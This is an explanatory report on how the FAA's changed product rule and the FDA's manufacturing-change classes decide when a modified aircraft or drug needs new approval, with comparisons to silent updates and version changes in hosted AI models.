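# When a change to an approved product needs new approval: aircraft, medicines and updates to AI models

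## What it means to classify a change

Regulators approve an aircraft or a medicine based on evidence about one version of it, but the maker then goes on changing the product. An aircraft company might fit a different engine, or a drug company might move production to another plant. Classifying a change means assigning it to a category that determines how much the maker must show again and whether the regulator must agree before the changed product reaches users. Without these categories, a regulator would have to treat every altered bracket as a new aircraft or let changes accumulate until the approval no longer described the product. Providers of AI models face a similar problem because they keep altering their models after release. Lawmakers have begun to attach duties to "substantial" or "material" changes in AI systems, but these terms rarely come with a clear threshold, as Abraham and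 Bucknall (2026) observe in *Silent Updates*.

### What an approval covers

In American aviation the approval is a type certificate, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues for the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. Under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations, a type certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet and the regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance. The type design consists mostly of drawings, specifications, and information on dimensions, materials and processes. It also includes any other data needed to judge, by comparison, whether later products of the same type are airworthy. During certification, an applicant may not alter an aircraft between showing that it conforms to the type design and presenting it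 to the FAA for tests, unless the FAA agrees otherwise.

A type certificate records the regulations that the design had to meet. These are normally the airworthiness requirements in effect on the day of the application, plus any special conditions that the FAA wrote for novel features. Together they form the certification basis, which the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) defines as also including any exemptions, and any findings that some other feature makes up for a requirement the design does not meet. The certificate stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. A design can therefore stay in production under rules that the FAA has since tightened, and each change to it raises the question of which year's rules should apply.

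The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves most new drugs through a new drug application (NDA) and licenses biological products such as vaccines separately. In both cases, the approval covers how the company makes the product. The U.S. Code's *Manufacturing changes*, which Congress enacted in 1997, treats the manufacturing process as something the FDA has approved along with the drug. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* accordingly requires the holder to tell the FDA about every change to the conditions established in the NDA, unless the NDA already allows it. This includes changes to formulation, specifications, quality controls, equipment and facilities. The rules cover more than the formula because the formula alone does not determine what the patient receives. A different plastic in the container can alter the impurities in the drug, and a different sterilisation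 method can leave it less reliably sterile. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA gives permission to build an aircraft in a production approval that is separate from the type certificate.

An AI model usually has no approval that a change could affect. In the United States, the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did not create a licence. Its section 3(c), quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), rules out reading that section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not forbid a licence, and Congress could still create one. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House's framework for vetting the most capable models before release would be confidential and voluntary for companies. Permits are so far only a proposal. *Democrats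 Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a draft bill under which a new federal department would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI.

State and European law go somewhat further. *California SB 53* (2025) is a law on the largest models whose declared aim is transparency. As reproduced by CounselStack, it requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Nobody has to approve the report. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the older regimes because it provides for a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, of AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists the kinds of change that bear on that assessment, including changes outside the model itself, such as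 new data sources, upgraded software libraries, revised instructions for use and a redesigned procedure for human override.

Where no licence exists, other documents serve some of the same purposes. Providers publish evaluations, often in a system card, which describes a model's abilities, test results and safeguards. A provider may also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Like a type certificate, a safety case applies to the system as it was when examined. Even when there is no approval to invalidate, an update can leave customers and officials relying on test results from a model that has since been replaced, so the comparison with aircraft and medicines is mostly about evidence.

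### Three questions that go under one name

People ask whether a change "needs approval" and may mean any of three things:

- whether the regulator must approve the change at all;
- whether that approval must come before release;
- which rules and which evidence the maker must go back to.

The answers vary independently, and much of the confusion about the aviation and drug rules comes from treating a class that settles one of these questions as if it settled another.

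In aviation, every change to a type design needs some kind of approval. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness, and lets the applicant obtain approval by a method acceptable to the FAA before submitting any supporting data. All other changes are major. For a major change, the applicant must supply the data, and show and certify that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules. Section 21.101, the core of the changed product rule, applies only at this point, and it determines which edition of the rules the change must meet. The default is the edition in force on the date of the application. A major change that the FAA finds "not significant" still needs FAA approval, but the applicant may use an earlier edition, though not one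 older than the rules already in the type certificate.

The FDA's classes for manufacturing changes mainly determine when a company may distribute the changed drug. Whatever the class, the law requires the holder of the drug's approval to validate the effects of the change before distribution. If a change has a substantial potential to harm the product's quality, the company must wait for approval. If the potential is moderate, it may usually start shipping 30 days after the FDA receives the filing, and if the potential is minimal, it describes the change in its next annual report. A drug with a moderate change can therefore be on sale while the FDA is still reviewing it, and if the FDA then disapproves the change, it may order the company to stop distribution. The evidence required can also affect the class, since a change that calls for a new study of equivalence between the old and new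 drug counts as major for that reason. The word "minor" has different consequences in the two fields, because a minor design change to an aircraft needs approval, though by a light procedure, while a minor drug change needs none before sale.

California's statute requires no approval, but timing still matters because the developer must publish its report by the day of deployment. On evidence, the closest AI counterpart to section 21.101 is in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on evaluation methods. According to the paper, a conclusion about whether a model suits a particular use rests on a chain of inferences, and an update reopens those links "whose object, conditions, or assumptions it changes". An evaluator can often reuse the task definitions, the scoring procedure and the evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow, but claims about the model's outputs need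 fresh evidence once the tested version has changed materially. Similarly, under section 21.101 a change is automatically significant if the assumptions used for certification no longer hold. The FAA counts the aircraft's mission and its pilots' training among those assumptions. Both schemes start from what the earlier finding relied on, and both assume that someone can tell which of those things a change has affected, which is the much harder step for an AI model.

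### Where a hosted model can change

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a provider's computers and that customers reach over the internet. Customers hold no copy, so the provider can alter the model for all of them at once, and nobody has to install anything. A request passes through several components on its way to an answer, and the provider can change any of them:

- The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has set and that turn an input into an output.
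- The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's own message.
- Safety classifiers are separate programs, often small models themselves, that screen requests or answers and can block them.
- Retrieval feeds the model documents from a search index or database, and tools let it act through other software, for instance by running code.
- Routing is the step that sends each request to one of several models or settings.
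- Serving software and hardware carry out the arithmetic, and a choice made there, such as storing the weights at lower numerical precision, can shift the answers although nobody has trained anything.

Providers usually change a model's weights after the main training by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They might do this to add a skill, correct an error or alter which requests the model refuses. Fine-tuning commonly leaves the model's architecture and size unchanged, so a description of its parts would not show the difference, whereas an aircraft's drawings would show an engine swap.

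Abraham and Bucknall sort these components into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and the interface it offers to programmers (the API), as well as switches from one model to another mid-conversation. The layers overlap. For example, they place reduced precision in the model layer, though it is just as much a decision about how to serve the model. More usefully, they observe that existing obligations apply mainly to the weights, while many changes happen elsewhere. Their example is Microsoft's Azure service, which by default applies content filtering that OpenAI's own API lacks, so customers of the two services get different behaviour from the same GPT-5 model. This is a difference between two hosts rather than a change over time, but it shows that behaviour can differ while the model's name stays the same.

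A model's name does not always identify exactly what is running. A snapshot name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed version. The provider can later point an alias, such as gpt-5, to a different version; Google says in its Vertex AI documentation that its auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model". Software built on an alias receives improvements and any other changes without any effort from its developer. An undated name is not always an alias, because Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots from its Claude 4.6 generation onwards. Even for a snapshot, the name returned with an answer is the provider's own assertion, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it match those that the provider evaluated.

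A silent update is a change that materially affects a deployed AI system's behaviour without public notice tied to a named version and date. An unannounced adjustment to a safety classifier qualifies even if the model's weights do not change. A complete retraining does not qualify if the provider announces it under a new version name with a date, even if its effects are large. The term refers to disclosure rather than harm, and a silent update may be an improvement. The definition depends on the word "materially", which a classification of changes would have to define. Drug law does not permit an equivalent. A company that altered an approved condition beyond the permitted variations and never notified the FDA would be in breach, even if the alteration was harmless.

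### Four ways to sort a change

This report compares four ways to classify a change. The first goes by what the maker altered, as section 21.101 largely does in relying on an aircraft's configuration and principles of construction. The second goes by the change's potential for harm, which is the FDA's stated test. The third relies on a plan agreed in advance: the FDA can approve a protocol that names types of change and the test results each must achieve, and the EU's AI Act exempts certain predetermined changes from reassessment. The fourth goes by measured behaviour. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), for instance, proposes that US government agencies give extra process to any update of their AI systems that shifts outcomes past a threshold set beforehand. Actual rules mix these approaches. The FDA illustrates "substantial potential" with a list of alterations, and the FAA's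 line between minor and major changes depends on effects. The approaches can give different results for a small edit with large consequences, which may pass a rule based on what was altered but fail a behavioural test, if the test measures the right behaviour. Judging potential harm or writing a plan also requires some idea of what a change will do, whereas measurement can wait for the result. The approaches differ too in how they treat a long series of changes that are each too small to matter alone, and in whether anyone outside the company can check the classification. They are not fully independent, however. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) argues that exempting a declared change presupposes evidence that the update altered behaviour only where its maker declared it would, and such evidence has to come from measurement.

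## Sorting by what was altered: the changed product rule

A maker can describe an alteration before building it, but may not know its effects until testing is over. Changes can therefore be sorted earlier by their design description, an approach American aviation has tried in detail. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), the final rule that introduced the present section 21.101, makes the case for it. A manufacturer needs to know early which airworthiness standards will apply, because until then it cannot settle the detailed design or promise its customers a particular performance. The FAA also saw no reason to hold the same alteration to different standards depending on whether the holder of a type certificate applied to amend it or an outside firm applied for a supplemental type certificate.

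The FAA mainly wanted to apply newer safety rules to old designs. Standards tighten over the years, and when someone asks to change an aircraft, the regulator can require it to meet the current ones without waiting for an accident. Some manufacturers doubted that this was the real motive. There was international concern that modified old designs had an unfair advantage over new ones, which had to meet later standards, and Fairchild Aircraft told the FAA that it suspected the problem was trade rather than safety. The FAA replied that concern about competition had helped to trigger the rule, but that the rule's justification was safety.

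### Why the FAA wrote the rule

Before the early 1940s, fitting a different engine meant applying for a new type certificate and meeting the standards then in force. This was not a great burden because the standards changed little over short periods. Once they began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor required a new certificate only when a change to the aircraft was quite extensive. Manufacturers later came to prefer developing existing designs, partly because all-new aircraft had become extremely expensive, and by 2000 some airplanes in production descended from models certificated 25 years earlier. Each version might differ little from the previous one but considerably from the original. The FAA did not call these airplanes unsafe and accepted that they had features meeting the intent of most current standards, but their makers did not have to demonstrate compliance with all of them.

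The old rule let the applicant choose between current standards and those in the type certificate. To require a newer standard, the FAA generally had to show that the older one was inadequate for the change. Under the 2000 rule, the latest standards apply unless the applicant justifies using others. More than half of the 90-odd comments on the proposal concerned small aircraft and supplemental certificates, and several warned that the cost would discourage owners from improving old airplanes. The FAA rejected that prediction but made a concession for aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less (3,000 for rotorcraft without turbine engines). For these, the standards in the type certificate still apply unless the FAA finds that a newer one is needed.

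To estimate the rule's effects, FAA staff drew a random sample of 250 past projects and applied the new test to the 227 with usable records. They judged that 49.3% of the changes would be not significant and another 9.7% would qualify for an exception. The remaining 41% or so would have to meet newer standards, which staff expected to add less than 10% to compliance costs in most cases. The FAA did not quantify the safety benefits. It argued that they would justify the costs because the rule excuses an applicant whenever compliance would cost more than the safety gain warrants. This argument assumes that officials can recognise those cases.

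### From a minor change to a new type certificate

An applicant starts by asking whether the change is minor. If it is, the light approval procedure applies and there is no need to work through section 21.101. A major change needs the full showing of compliance, and section 21.97 in the eCFR also obliges the applicant to tell the FAA how it showed this. What remains open is which standards the change must comply with, and whether an amended certificate is enough. The FAA sets out eight steps for settling this in its advisory circular:

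1. Identify the approved design that the project starts from, and describe the change.
2. Check that the change is not substantial.
3. Decide whether to meet the latest standards voluntarily.
4. Sort the changes into related and unrelated groups.
5. Classify each group as significant or not significant.
6. List the affected areas and propose standards for them.
7. Justify any exceptions from the latest standards.
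8. Check that the resulting certification basis is adequate.

The circular is guidance rather than law. An applicant may comply with section 21.101 by other means, but an applicant who uses the circular's method must follow all of it.

Step 2 applies section 21.19, which requires a new type certificate when a change in design, power, thrust or weight is extensive enough to need a "substantially complete investigation of compliance". The FAA looks at how much of the existing evidence still applies. If engineers can no longer use the earlier models and methods to argue that the new product resembles the old one, the change is substantial. The applicant must then apply for a new certificate, and the whole product, not just the altered part, must meet the standards in force on the date of that application.

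Section 21.19 used to list changes that always required a new certificate, including a change in the number of engines or rotors. The FAA removed the list in 2000, after granting many exemptions from it over the previous 25 years. Some of the listed changes had turned out to need a nearly complete investigation, and others had not. Similar examples then reappeared in the circular's guidance. A manufacturer that replaces an airliner's four engines with two should still expect to need a new certificate, but this now depends on a judgement about the work involved rather than a legal presumption about the type of alteration.

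At step 3, the applicant can skip the remaining classification by accepting the latest standards for the change and everything it affects. Those standards then become the baseline for later related changes in the same area. An applicant who wants to use older standards goes on to step 4.

### Describing and grouping the changes

In step 1, the FAA asks applicants to describe the purpose of a change in "high level" terms, such as a thrust increase, an avionics upgrade or a conversion from passengers to cargo, without complex technical detail. This allows an early answer, but it gives the applicant's description considerable influence over later steps. The FAA can reconsider if the design changes during certification in ways that matter to the whole aircraft. It gives no weight to the model name, which applicants choose for business reasons and which does not reliably show how similar two aircraft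 are.

Changes belong to the same group if one cannot exist without another, they depend on each other, or one is a prerequisite for another. In the circular's example, a manufacturer inserts a fuselage plug, an extra section that lengthens the cabin, so that an airplane can carry more passengers. The longer airplane weighs more and so may need more thrust. The plug, the added weight and the added thrust form one group because the extra seats depend on all of them. A new cabin interior would also belong to the group, since a longer cabin affects evacuation and occupant safety in an emergency landing. Even if the manufacturer does not change the interior, it counts as an affected area.

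Suppose that the manufacturer also modernises the flight deck. The FAA would judge that upgrade separately from the lengthened fuselage, because carrying more passengers does not require new avionics. It considers a comprehensive flight-deck upgrade typically significant, but a modest one might not be. If the manufacturer only replaced electromechanical displays with separate electronic ones, the new displays would normally have to meet only the older standards, while the lengthened fuselage would have to meet the latest.

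Grouping therefore prevents one large change from subjecting every unrelated improvement to the newest rules, which might lead manufacturers to postpone those improvements. But because the groups depend largely on purpose, two changes made for different reasons can fall into different groups and still interact in flight. The applicant has to catch this later, when tracing the areas that each change affects.

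### What makes a change significant

The applicant proposes a class for each group, and the FAA makes the final determination. Under section 21.101(b)(1), a change is automatically significant if it meets any one of three criteria, which the FAA applies to the product as a whole:

- **General configuration.** The change does not retain it, so that the result is distinct from other models, for example in its performance or in whether major components are interchangeable.
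- **Principles of construction.** The change does not retain them, because new materials or building methods affect the product's operating characteristics or inherent strength and call for extensive reinvestigation.
- **Assumptions used for certification.** These no longer hold, as when a manufacturer adds cabin pressurisation, adapts a landplane to operate from water, or extends flight beyond the approved design limits.

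A significant group of changes must meet the latest standards unless the applicant justifies an exception. Any other group can normally keep to the existing certification basis. Because the three criteria are broad, the FAA has published tables of classified examples, adopted jointly with the authorities of Brazil, Canada and the European Union. Applicants can look up their change in the tables or argue from a similar one. The following examples are for transport airplanes, the category that includes airliners.

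| Change | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four wing-mounted engines replaced by two | Substantial | Nearly all compliance needs investigating again |
| Longer or shorter cabin | Significant | New configuration; invalid assumptions |
| Composite instead of metal in primary structure | Significant | New principles of construction |
| Design weight raised by more than 10% | Significant | Loads exceed those assumed |
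| Separate avionics units replaced by a highly integrated system | Significant | Invalid assumptions |
| Voice-activated controls | Likely significant | Crew input of a kind not foreseen |
| Touchscreen controls | Typically not significant | Assumptions usually still hold |
| One integrated avionics system replaced by another | Not significant | Assumptions should be the same |
| Alternative engine in the same position, with less than 10% more thrust | Not significant | No change in the principles of propulsion |

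The classification depends on the extent of a change as well as its kind. Replacing metal with composite is significant in the primary structure and substantial across the whole airplane. An unusual construction method confined to a single component is not significant, because it does not affect the product as a whole. The numerical limits make some classifications easy to predict, but they are guidance for typical cases. The FAA warns that combinations of changes can alter a classification, and a series of earlier changes can too.

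Of the 29 significant changes that the FAA's tables list for transport airplanes, 24 are marked as meeting the third criterion, invalidating the assumptions used for certification, and 14 of these meet no other criterion. The 14 include the examples in which software and electronics matter most: integrated avionics, new methods of crew input, fly-by-wire controls, automatic landing, and digital engine control. The FAA finds no change in the general configuration or the principles of construction in any of these, so a rule based only on the aircraft's shape and materials would miss them all.

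A description of the altered part is not always enough to classify a change, because whether an assumption still holds depends on what the change does. The FAA lists installing an autopilot among the changes that are not significant, but adds that some installations introduce new ways to fail and make existing failures more hazardous, which can invalidate the assumptions. The table of significant changes includes fly-by-wire, in which electronic signals connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces, but completing the conversion on an airplane that already has some fly-by-wire may be classed as not significant. In both cases, somebody has to analyse failures, handling and the crew's workload before the change can be reliably classified.

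This flexibility makes the criterion useful but hard to apply. The circular defines the assumptions as the evaluations and decisions that led to the approval of the original product's characteristics. These include the methods the maker used to show compliance, so the category is very wide. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), written to advise the FAA, describes the definition as difficult to apply consistently, especially outside the published examples. The committee also reports a perception that regulators use it as a "wild card" to classify a change as significant. It gives no count of such cases, so this is better evidence of distrust than of misuse. Still, if experienced applicants cannot tell how regulators will apply the criterion, the rule loses some of the predictability that was meant to be its advantage.

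This approach would be harder to apply to a hosted AI model. The table lists replacing one integrated avionics system with another as not significant, because the assumptions behind the first should also fit the second. Described at a similarly high level, a fine-tuned model would look like a like-for-like replacement, even if it behaved very differently. A regulator could add a criterion about invalid assumptions, as the FAA did, but it would then need evidence of how the new model behaves before it could classify the update.

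### Tracing the affected areas

Once a change has been classified, the applicant must work out how far its effects extend. In 2000, the FAA required applicants to show that "the changed product" complied, with an exception for areas that the change did not affect. It amended the wording in December 2012, and the eCFR text now includes that limit in the basic requirement, which refers to "the change and areas affected by the change". The boundary of the affected area matters because a significant change brings in the latest standards only inside it, and the old ones remain elsewhere.

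The area affected by a change often extends well beyond the parts that engineers altered. A fuselage plug can affect the airplane's performance and handling. A cargo door can change the loads on the frame or floor elsewhere. In one of the FAA's examples, a manufacturer adds a fuel tank and a fuel-conditioning device, which change how fuel moves through the system, so the unaltered tanks are also part of the affected area. In practice, an area is affected if it needs a new finding of compliance, regardless of which edition of the standards applies. To exclude an area, an applicant must give the FAA an acceptable justification.

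The physical alteration is a particularly poor guide to what a change affects when the change involves software or displays. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee points out that a new software version can change what an aircraft does without any physical change. In the committee's example of a single replacement cockpit display, the affected hardware is the display, its mounting and the nearby wiring. But the general safety standard for aircraft systems also requires the applicant to consider how a failure of the display might spread to other systems or mislead the crew. The assessment of a new software alert has to cover its effect on the pilots' workload and on the other alerts they may be hearing. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed how much these assessments matter. The committee says that setting the boundary of the affected area has historically been among the most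 contentious parts of the process.

The rule lets unaffected areas keep their existing standards, however old. Before the FAA adopted it, the United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority objected that a product should not be able to use outdated safety standards indefinitely merely because it was a changed product and not a new one. It argued that even the untouched areas should eventually have to meet newer standards. The FAA considered requiring a complete recertification every ten years but judged it impracticable. It also argued that forcing redesigns on unaffected areas could be unreasonably costly and could even make an aircraft less safe, by introducing unforeseen problems into parts that worked. That argument is serious for a design with a long and relevant service record, but weaker for a hazard so rare that the record would not yet show it.

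### Exceptions and special conditions

Even inside the area affected by a significant change, an applicant may use an earlier edition of a standard where compliance with the latest one "would not contribute materially to the level of safety" or would be impractical. The FAA decides this standard by standard, so the rules that apply to one change can come from different years.

For the first exception, the applicant must show that the existing design, or relevant experience with it, already provides a comparable level of safety. The FAA gives the example of a manufacturer that adds winglets (upturned wingtips) and, as part of that change, installs a few new fasteners in the wing's fuel tank. The latest standard requires structural protection against lightning. The new fasteners have sealing caps, which exceed the older standard but do not meet the latest one. If the manufacturer can show that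 full compliance would not materially improve safety, the FAA can accept the older standard, but the caps then become a mandatory part of the approved design.

Service experience can support the same exception. The FAA sees little sense in redesigning a well-understood part with an acceptable record just to meet a new standard. It will not accept this argument if the new standard was written to correct a deficiency in that design, or if the record isn't relevant to the hazard. One commenter on the 2000 rule worried that an older version of an aircraft might not have flown long enough to reveal very improbable failures, and that an applicant might cite the uneventful record of a newer version that already met the later standard. The FAA answered that it would count only the record of the version in question. That rules out relying on the newer version's record, but a short record without accidents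 is still weak evidence about a rare failure.

Impracticality arises only after the parties have accepted that the newer standard would improve safety materially. The applicant must then show that the cost is out of proportion to the gain. In its 2000 analysis, the FAA named four things to weigh:

- how often the hazard occurs;
- how severe it could be;
- how well the design would reduce it by meeting the standard;
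- what resources compliance would take.

When an applicant seeks an exception for impracticality, the FAA considers the cost of redesign and of demonstrating compliance, but not the cost of revising drawings or the applicant's size and finances. The FAA acknowledges that clear criteria are hard to specify, and finds that the argument is more likely to succeed when the applicant and the agency agree early that the effort would bring only a small improvement. The public has had no formal part in those discussions. In 2024, Congress directed the FAA to propose a rule that would require public notice and comment before the agency grants such an exception.

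If a design feature is novel or unusual and even the current regulations are inadequate for it, section 21.101(d) requires the applicant to meet special conditions. These must provide a level of safety equal to that of the regulations in force on the application date. Needing special conditions does not by itself make a change significant or substantial, so an unusual component can face a new requirement written for it while the rest of the change stays under old rules.

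In Step 8, the FAA applies the same thinking to every major change, whatever its class. It checks that the proposed standards provide appropriate safety and that the change creates no unsafe feature. Its example is an electronic air data display, which shows the crew information such as airspeed, on an airplane whose old certification basis has no rules on lightning or strong radio fields. The FAA classifies the change as not significant but still requires compliance with the later rules on both hazards. This safeguard makes a wrong classification less dangerous. It also means that an applicant cannot determine all its obligations from the class, since the FAA can add any later standard that the new feature needs, even if the change is "not significant".

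### Whether newer standards can make a change significant

The rule and the 2016 circular appear to differ on whether a later standard can help make a design change significant. Section 21.101(b)(1) requires the FAA to consider a change in context with earlier design changes and with "all related revisions to the applicable regulations". When the FAA adopted those words, it explained that it would take account of standards issued since the latest certification basis, because a revision in the affected area might mean that the original assumptions were no longer valid. The circular appears to rule this out. Under it, applicants should concentrate on the design change and its impact on the existing product, and the importance of a later standard cannot make a change significant.

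The inconsistency stems from a disagreement about what the classification is for. A working group of aviation authorities from several countries told the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee that newer standards should count in the classification. One of its examples is a new avionics suite that works on different principles from the old one, introduced after regulators have revised the standard on crew alerts. On this view, the revision shows that regulators have learned something about the hazard, so the old approval rests on an outdated understanding even if the alteration looks modest. The argument is persuasive because new knowledge, like a change to the product, can invalidate an assumption.

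The committee disagreed. It warned that officials would have to judge the importance of each new standard without an agreed method, and that authorities in different countries would reach different conclusions about the same aircraft. It also objected that if one revised standard made a change significant, the latest edition of every standard for the affected area would apply, including those that nobody thought urgent. A manufacturer might then abandon a useful safety improvement. The committee added that there was no past case in which a newer standard alone had made a change significant. This is weak support, because the FAA tells applicants in its guidance that a newer standard alone cannot make a change significant.

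Step 8 narrows the practical gap, because the FAA can impose the revised standard on crew alerts without calling the whole upgrade significant. When the FAA finds the old basis inadequate, it adds the standards that the feature needs, but when it finds the change significant, the latest edition still becomes the default across the affected area and the applicant must argue for each exception. In July 2026 the committee recommended that the FAA delete the reference to revised regulations from the rule, but the eCFR text of August 2026 still contained it.

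## Sorting by potential for harm: manufacturing supplements

Under the changed product rule, a change's effects count mainly through the criterion on certification assumptions, which applicants find hard to predict. American drug law instead classifies manufacturing changes mainly by their possible effects. Under section 506A of the federal drug statute, a manufacturing change is major if it has "substantial potential to adversely affect" the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, so far as these relate to safety or effectiveness. Roughly, identity means that the product contains the right substance, strength is the amount of that substance, purity is freedom from contaminants, and potency is the ability to produce the intended effect. Quality is broader and includes characteristics such as how a tablet dissolves.

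A company has to classify a manufacturing change by its potential for harm, often before tests have shown whether the change does any harm.

### The case for sorting this way

Regulators review changes because some could hurt patients, so it makes sense to look hardest at those most likely to. Sorting changes by what the maker altered identifies these only roughly. A drug's specification, for example, lists the tests and limits that each batch must meet. Adding a test and deleting one both alter this document, but adding one makes the company more likely to catch a bad batch, while deleting one makes it less likely. Under section 314.70 in the eCFR, a company that adds a test to give greater assurance of quality may ship the drug as soon as the FDA receives its filing, but a company that deletes a test must normally wait for approval.

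If the company deletes the test to match an official compendium, a published set of drug standards such as the United States Pharmacopeia, it may ship after 30 days. The FDA explained in its final rule (Federal Register, 2004) that the Pharmacopeia's process had let the FDA and the public consider the change in general, but that the FDA had not yet considered it for each drug affected. The three filings involve much the same kind of change but differ in how much could go wrong unnoticed.

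The approach also rests on experiments that the FDA sponsored in the 1990s, at the University of Maryland and elsewhere, to find out which changes in chemistry and manufacturing affected the performance of ordinary tablets and capsules. The agency then kept close scrutiny for the changes most likely to matter and relaxed it for the rest. Congress wrote this approach into law in 1997. According to the FDA's *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry; Request for Comments* (2026), requiring approval for fewer changes can prevent delays in distribution, save companies money and let the agency's staff concentrate on the greatest risks. Companies may also be more willing to improve a process if they do not have to wait for approval.

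Another advantage is that the FDA can move a type of change between classes as knowledge grows. Section 506A allows it to do this by regulation or by guidance, and guidance is quicker to revise. The FAA's old list of changes that always needed a new type certificate was slower to correct because it was part of the regulation.

Drug companies were less impressed when the FDA proposed its rule in 1999. Many commenters argued that Congress had expected only a small number of changes to need prior approval, and several complained that the proposal added filing categories and paperwork. The FDA replied that keeping the categories in the regulation broad and putting the details in guidance would let it tighten or relax requirements in response to new research. It also predicted that fewer supplements would need prior approval. This approach is reasonable, but it depends on the FDA keeping its guidance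 up to date, and most of its main guidance on scaling up production dates from 1995 to 1997.

### Three classes and four filings

The law sets three levels of potential harm. The middle level has two types of filing, so there are four possible procedures. The examples below come from section 314.70.

| Potential for harm | Filing | When the company may distribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Prior approval supplement | After the FDA approves it | Changing the amount of an inactive ingredient; removing a step from aseptic (germ-free) processing; altering the synthesis in a way that may change the impurities |
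| Moderate | Changes-being-effected supplement, 30 days (CBE-30) | 30 days after the FDA receives it | Changing the container and its seal without affecting the drug's quality; deleting a test to match an official compendium |
| Moderate | Changes-being-effected supplement (CBE-0) | When the FDA receives it | Adding a test to the specification; strengthening a warning on the label |
| Minimal | Annual report | Without a prior filing | Replacing equipment with the same design; removing a colouring; stamping a code on an ordinary tablet |

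During the 30 days, the FDA can object that the change needs prior approval after all or that required information is missing. The company must then hold the changed drug back until it has obtained the approval or supplied the information. The FDA can raise either objection before it has decided whether the data support the change, so the waiting period is mainly a check on the company's classification and paperwork. That decision can come after the drug has gone on sale. The FDA can then order the company to stop distribution, but people may already have taken the drug.

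The FDA has even less opportunity to catch a mistake in the other filings that allow distribution without approval. A CBE-0 filing has no waiting period, and officials may first learn of a minor change from the next annual report. A company that wrongly classed a harmful change as minor could therefore sell the altered drug for months before anyone outside the company reviewed that decision. Drug regulators accept this risk because they expect changes in this class to do little damage even if the company has made a mistake, but that reasoning holds only if companies can reliably recognise which changes belong in the class.

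### Testing in every class

For every class of change, section 314.70(a)(2) requires the company to assess the change's effects before distributing the drug. The FDA's 1999 proposal, like the statute, used "validate". The agency changed this to "assess" in the final rule but kept the duty.

The company tests a change whatever its class. A prior approval supplement must describe the studies the company performed and include the data. The annual report on a minor change must also include test data, along with the date of the change and a statement that the company has assessed its effects. The main difference is that the FDA sees the evidence in a supplement before patients receive the drug, and the evidence in an annual report afterwards.

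Testing makes an error in the forecast less dangerous because it may reveal harm that the company did not expect. But the two safeguards can fail together, because the company relies on the same understanding of how a change could affect the drug when it chooses the tests and the class. If it overlooks a way the change could cause harm, it may classify the change too low and run tests that cannot detect the problem.

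### Levels of change in the scale-up guidances

A company cannot tell from the word "substantial" how much extra lubricant it may add to a tablet. The FDA answers such questions in its guidances on scale-up and postapproval changes, known as SUPAC. The first, *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes* (1995), covers tablets and capsules that release their drug promptly. Later ones cover slow-release forms, creams and ointments, and manufacturing equipment.

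The FDA divides changes into three levels. A Level 1 change is unlikely to have any detectable impact on the product's quality and performance, a Level 2 change could have a significant impact, and a Level 3 change is likely to have one. For each level, the FDA recommends tests and a type of filing. The level alone does not determine a change's legal class, because the filing also depends on the kind of change. For example, a Level 2 change in ingredients needs prior approval, but a Level 3 change of site does not.

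| Change | Level | Main evidence beyond routine batch tests | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving production within one facility, with the same equipment, procedures and experienced staff | 1 | None | Annual report |
| Moving to a different campus, with the same equipment and procedures | 3 | Stability data; comparison of dissolution | Changes-being-effected supplement |
| Making batches up to 10 times the size of the test batch | 1 | Long-term stability data on one batch | Annual report |
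| Making batches more than 10 times that size | 2 | Stability data; comparison of dissolution | Changes-being-effected supplement |
| Using equipment with a different design and operating principle | 2 | Stability data; comparison of dissolution in five liquids | Prior approval supplement |
| Pressing tablets from dry powder instead of wet granules | 3 | Stability data; dissolution test; usually a study in people | Prior approval supplement |

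The table shows that the FDA can turn a general test of harm into something a factory manager can look up. The system is based on risk, but it still relies on descriptions of what the company changed. The research behind the guidance links each description to a likely effect. The FDA asks companies to contact its reviewers about changes the guidance doesn't cover, or about several changes made at once.

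### A worked tablet example

Suppose a 400 mg tablet contains 4 mg of magnesium stearate, a lubricant that keeps the powder from sticking to the press. The company wants to add more and remove an equal weight of filler. Magnesium stearate repels water, so too much of it can make a tablet dissolve more slowly.

The FDA's Level 1 limit for magnesium stearate is a change of 0.25% of the tablet's weight, or 1 mg here, so a change to 5 mg is within Level 1. The company runs its routine tests, puts one batch into a long-term stability study and describes the change in its annual report. A change to 6 mg reaches the Level 2 limit of 0.5%. The company must then wait for approval and supply a dissolution test and three months of stability data from storage under harsher conditions. A change to 7 mg is at Level 3, and the company normally has to conduct a bioequivalence study as well. In that study,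 each volunteer takes the old and new versions at different times, and researchers compare how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration rises.

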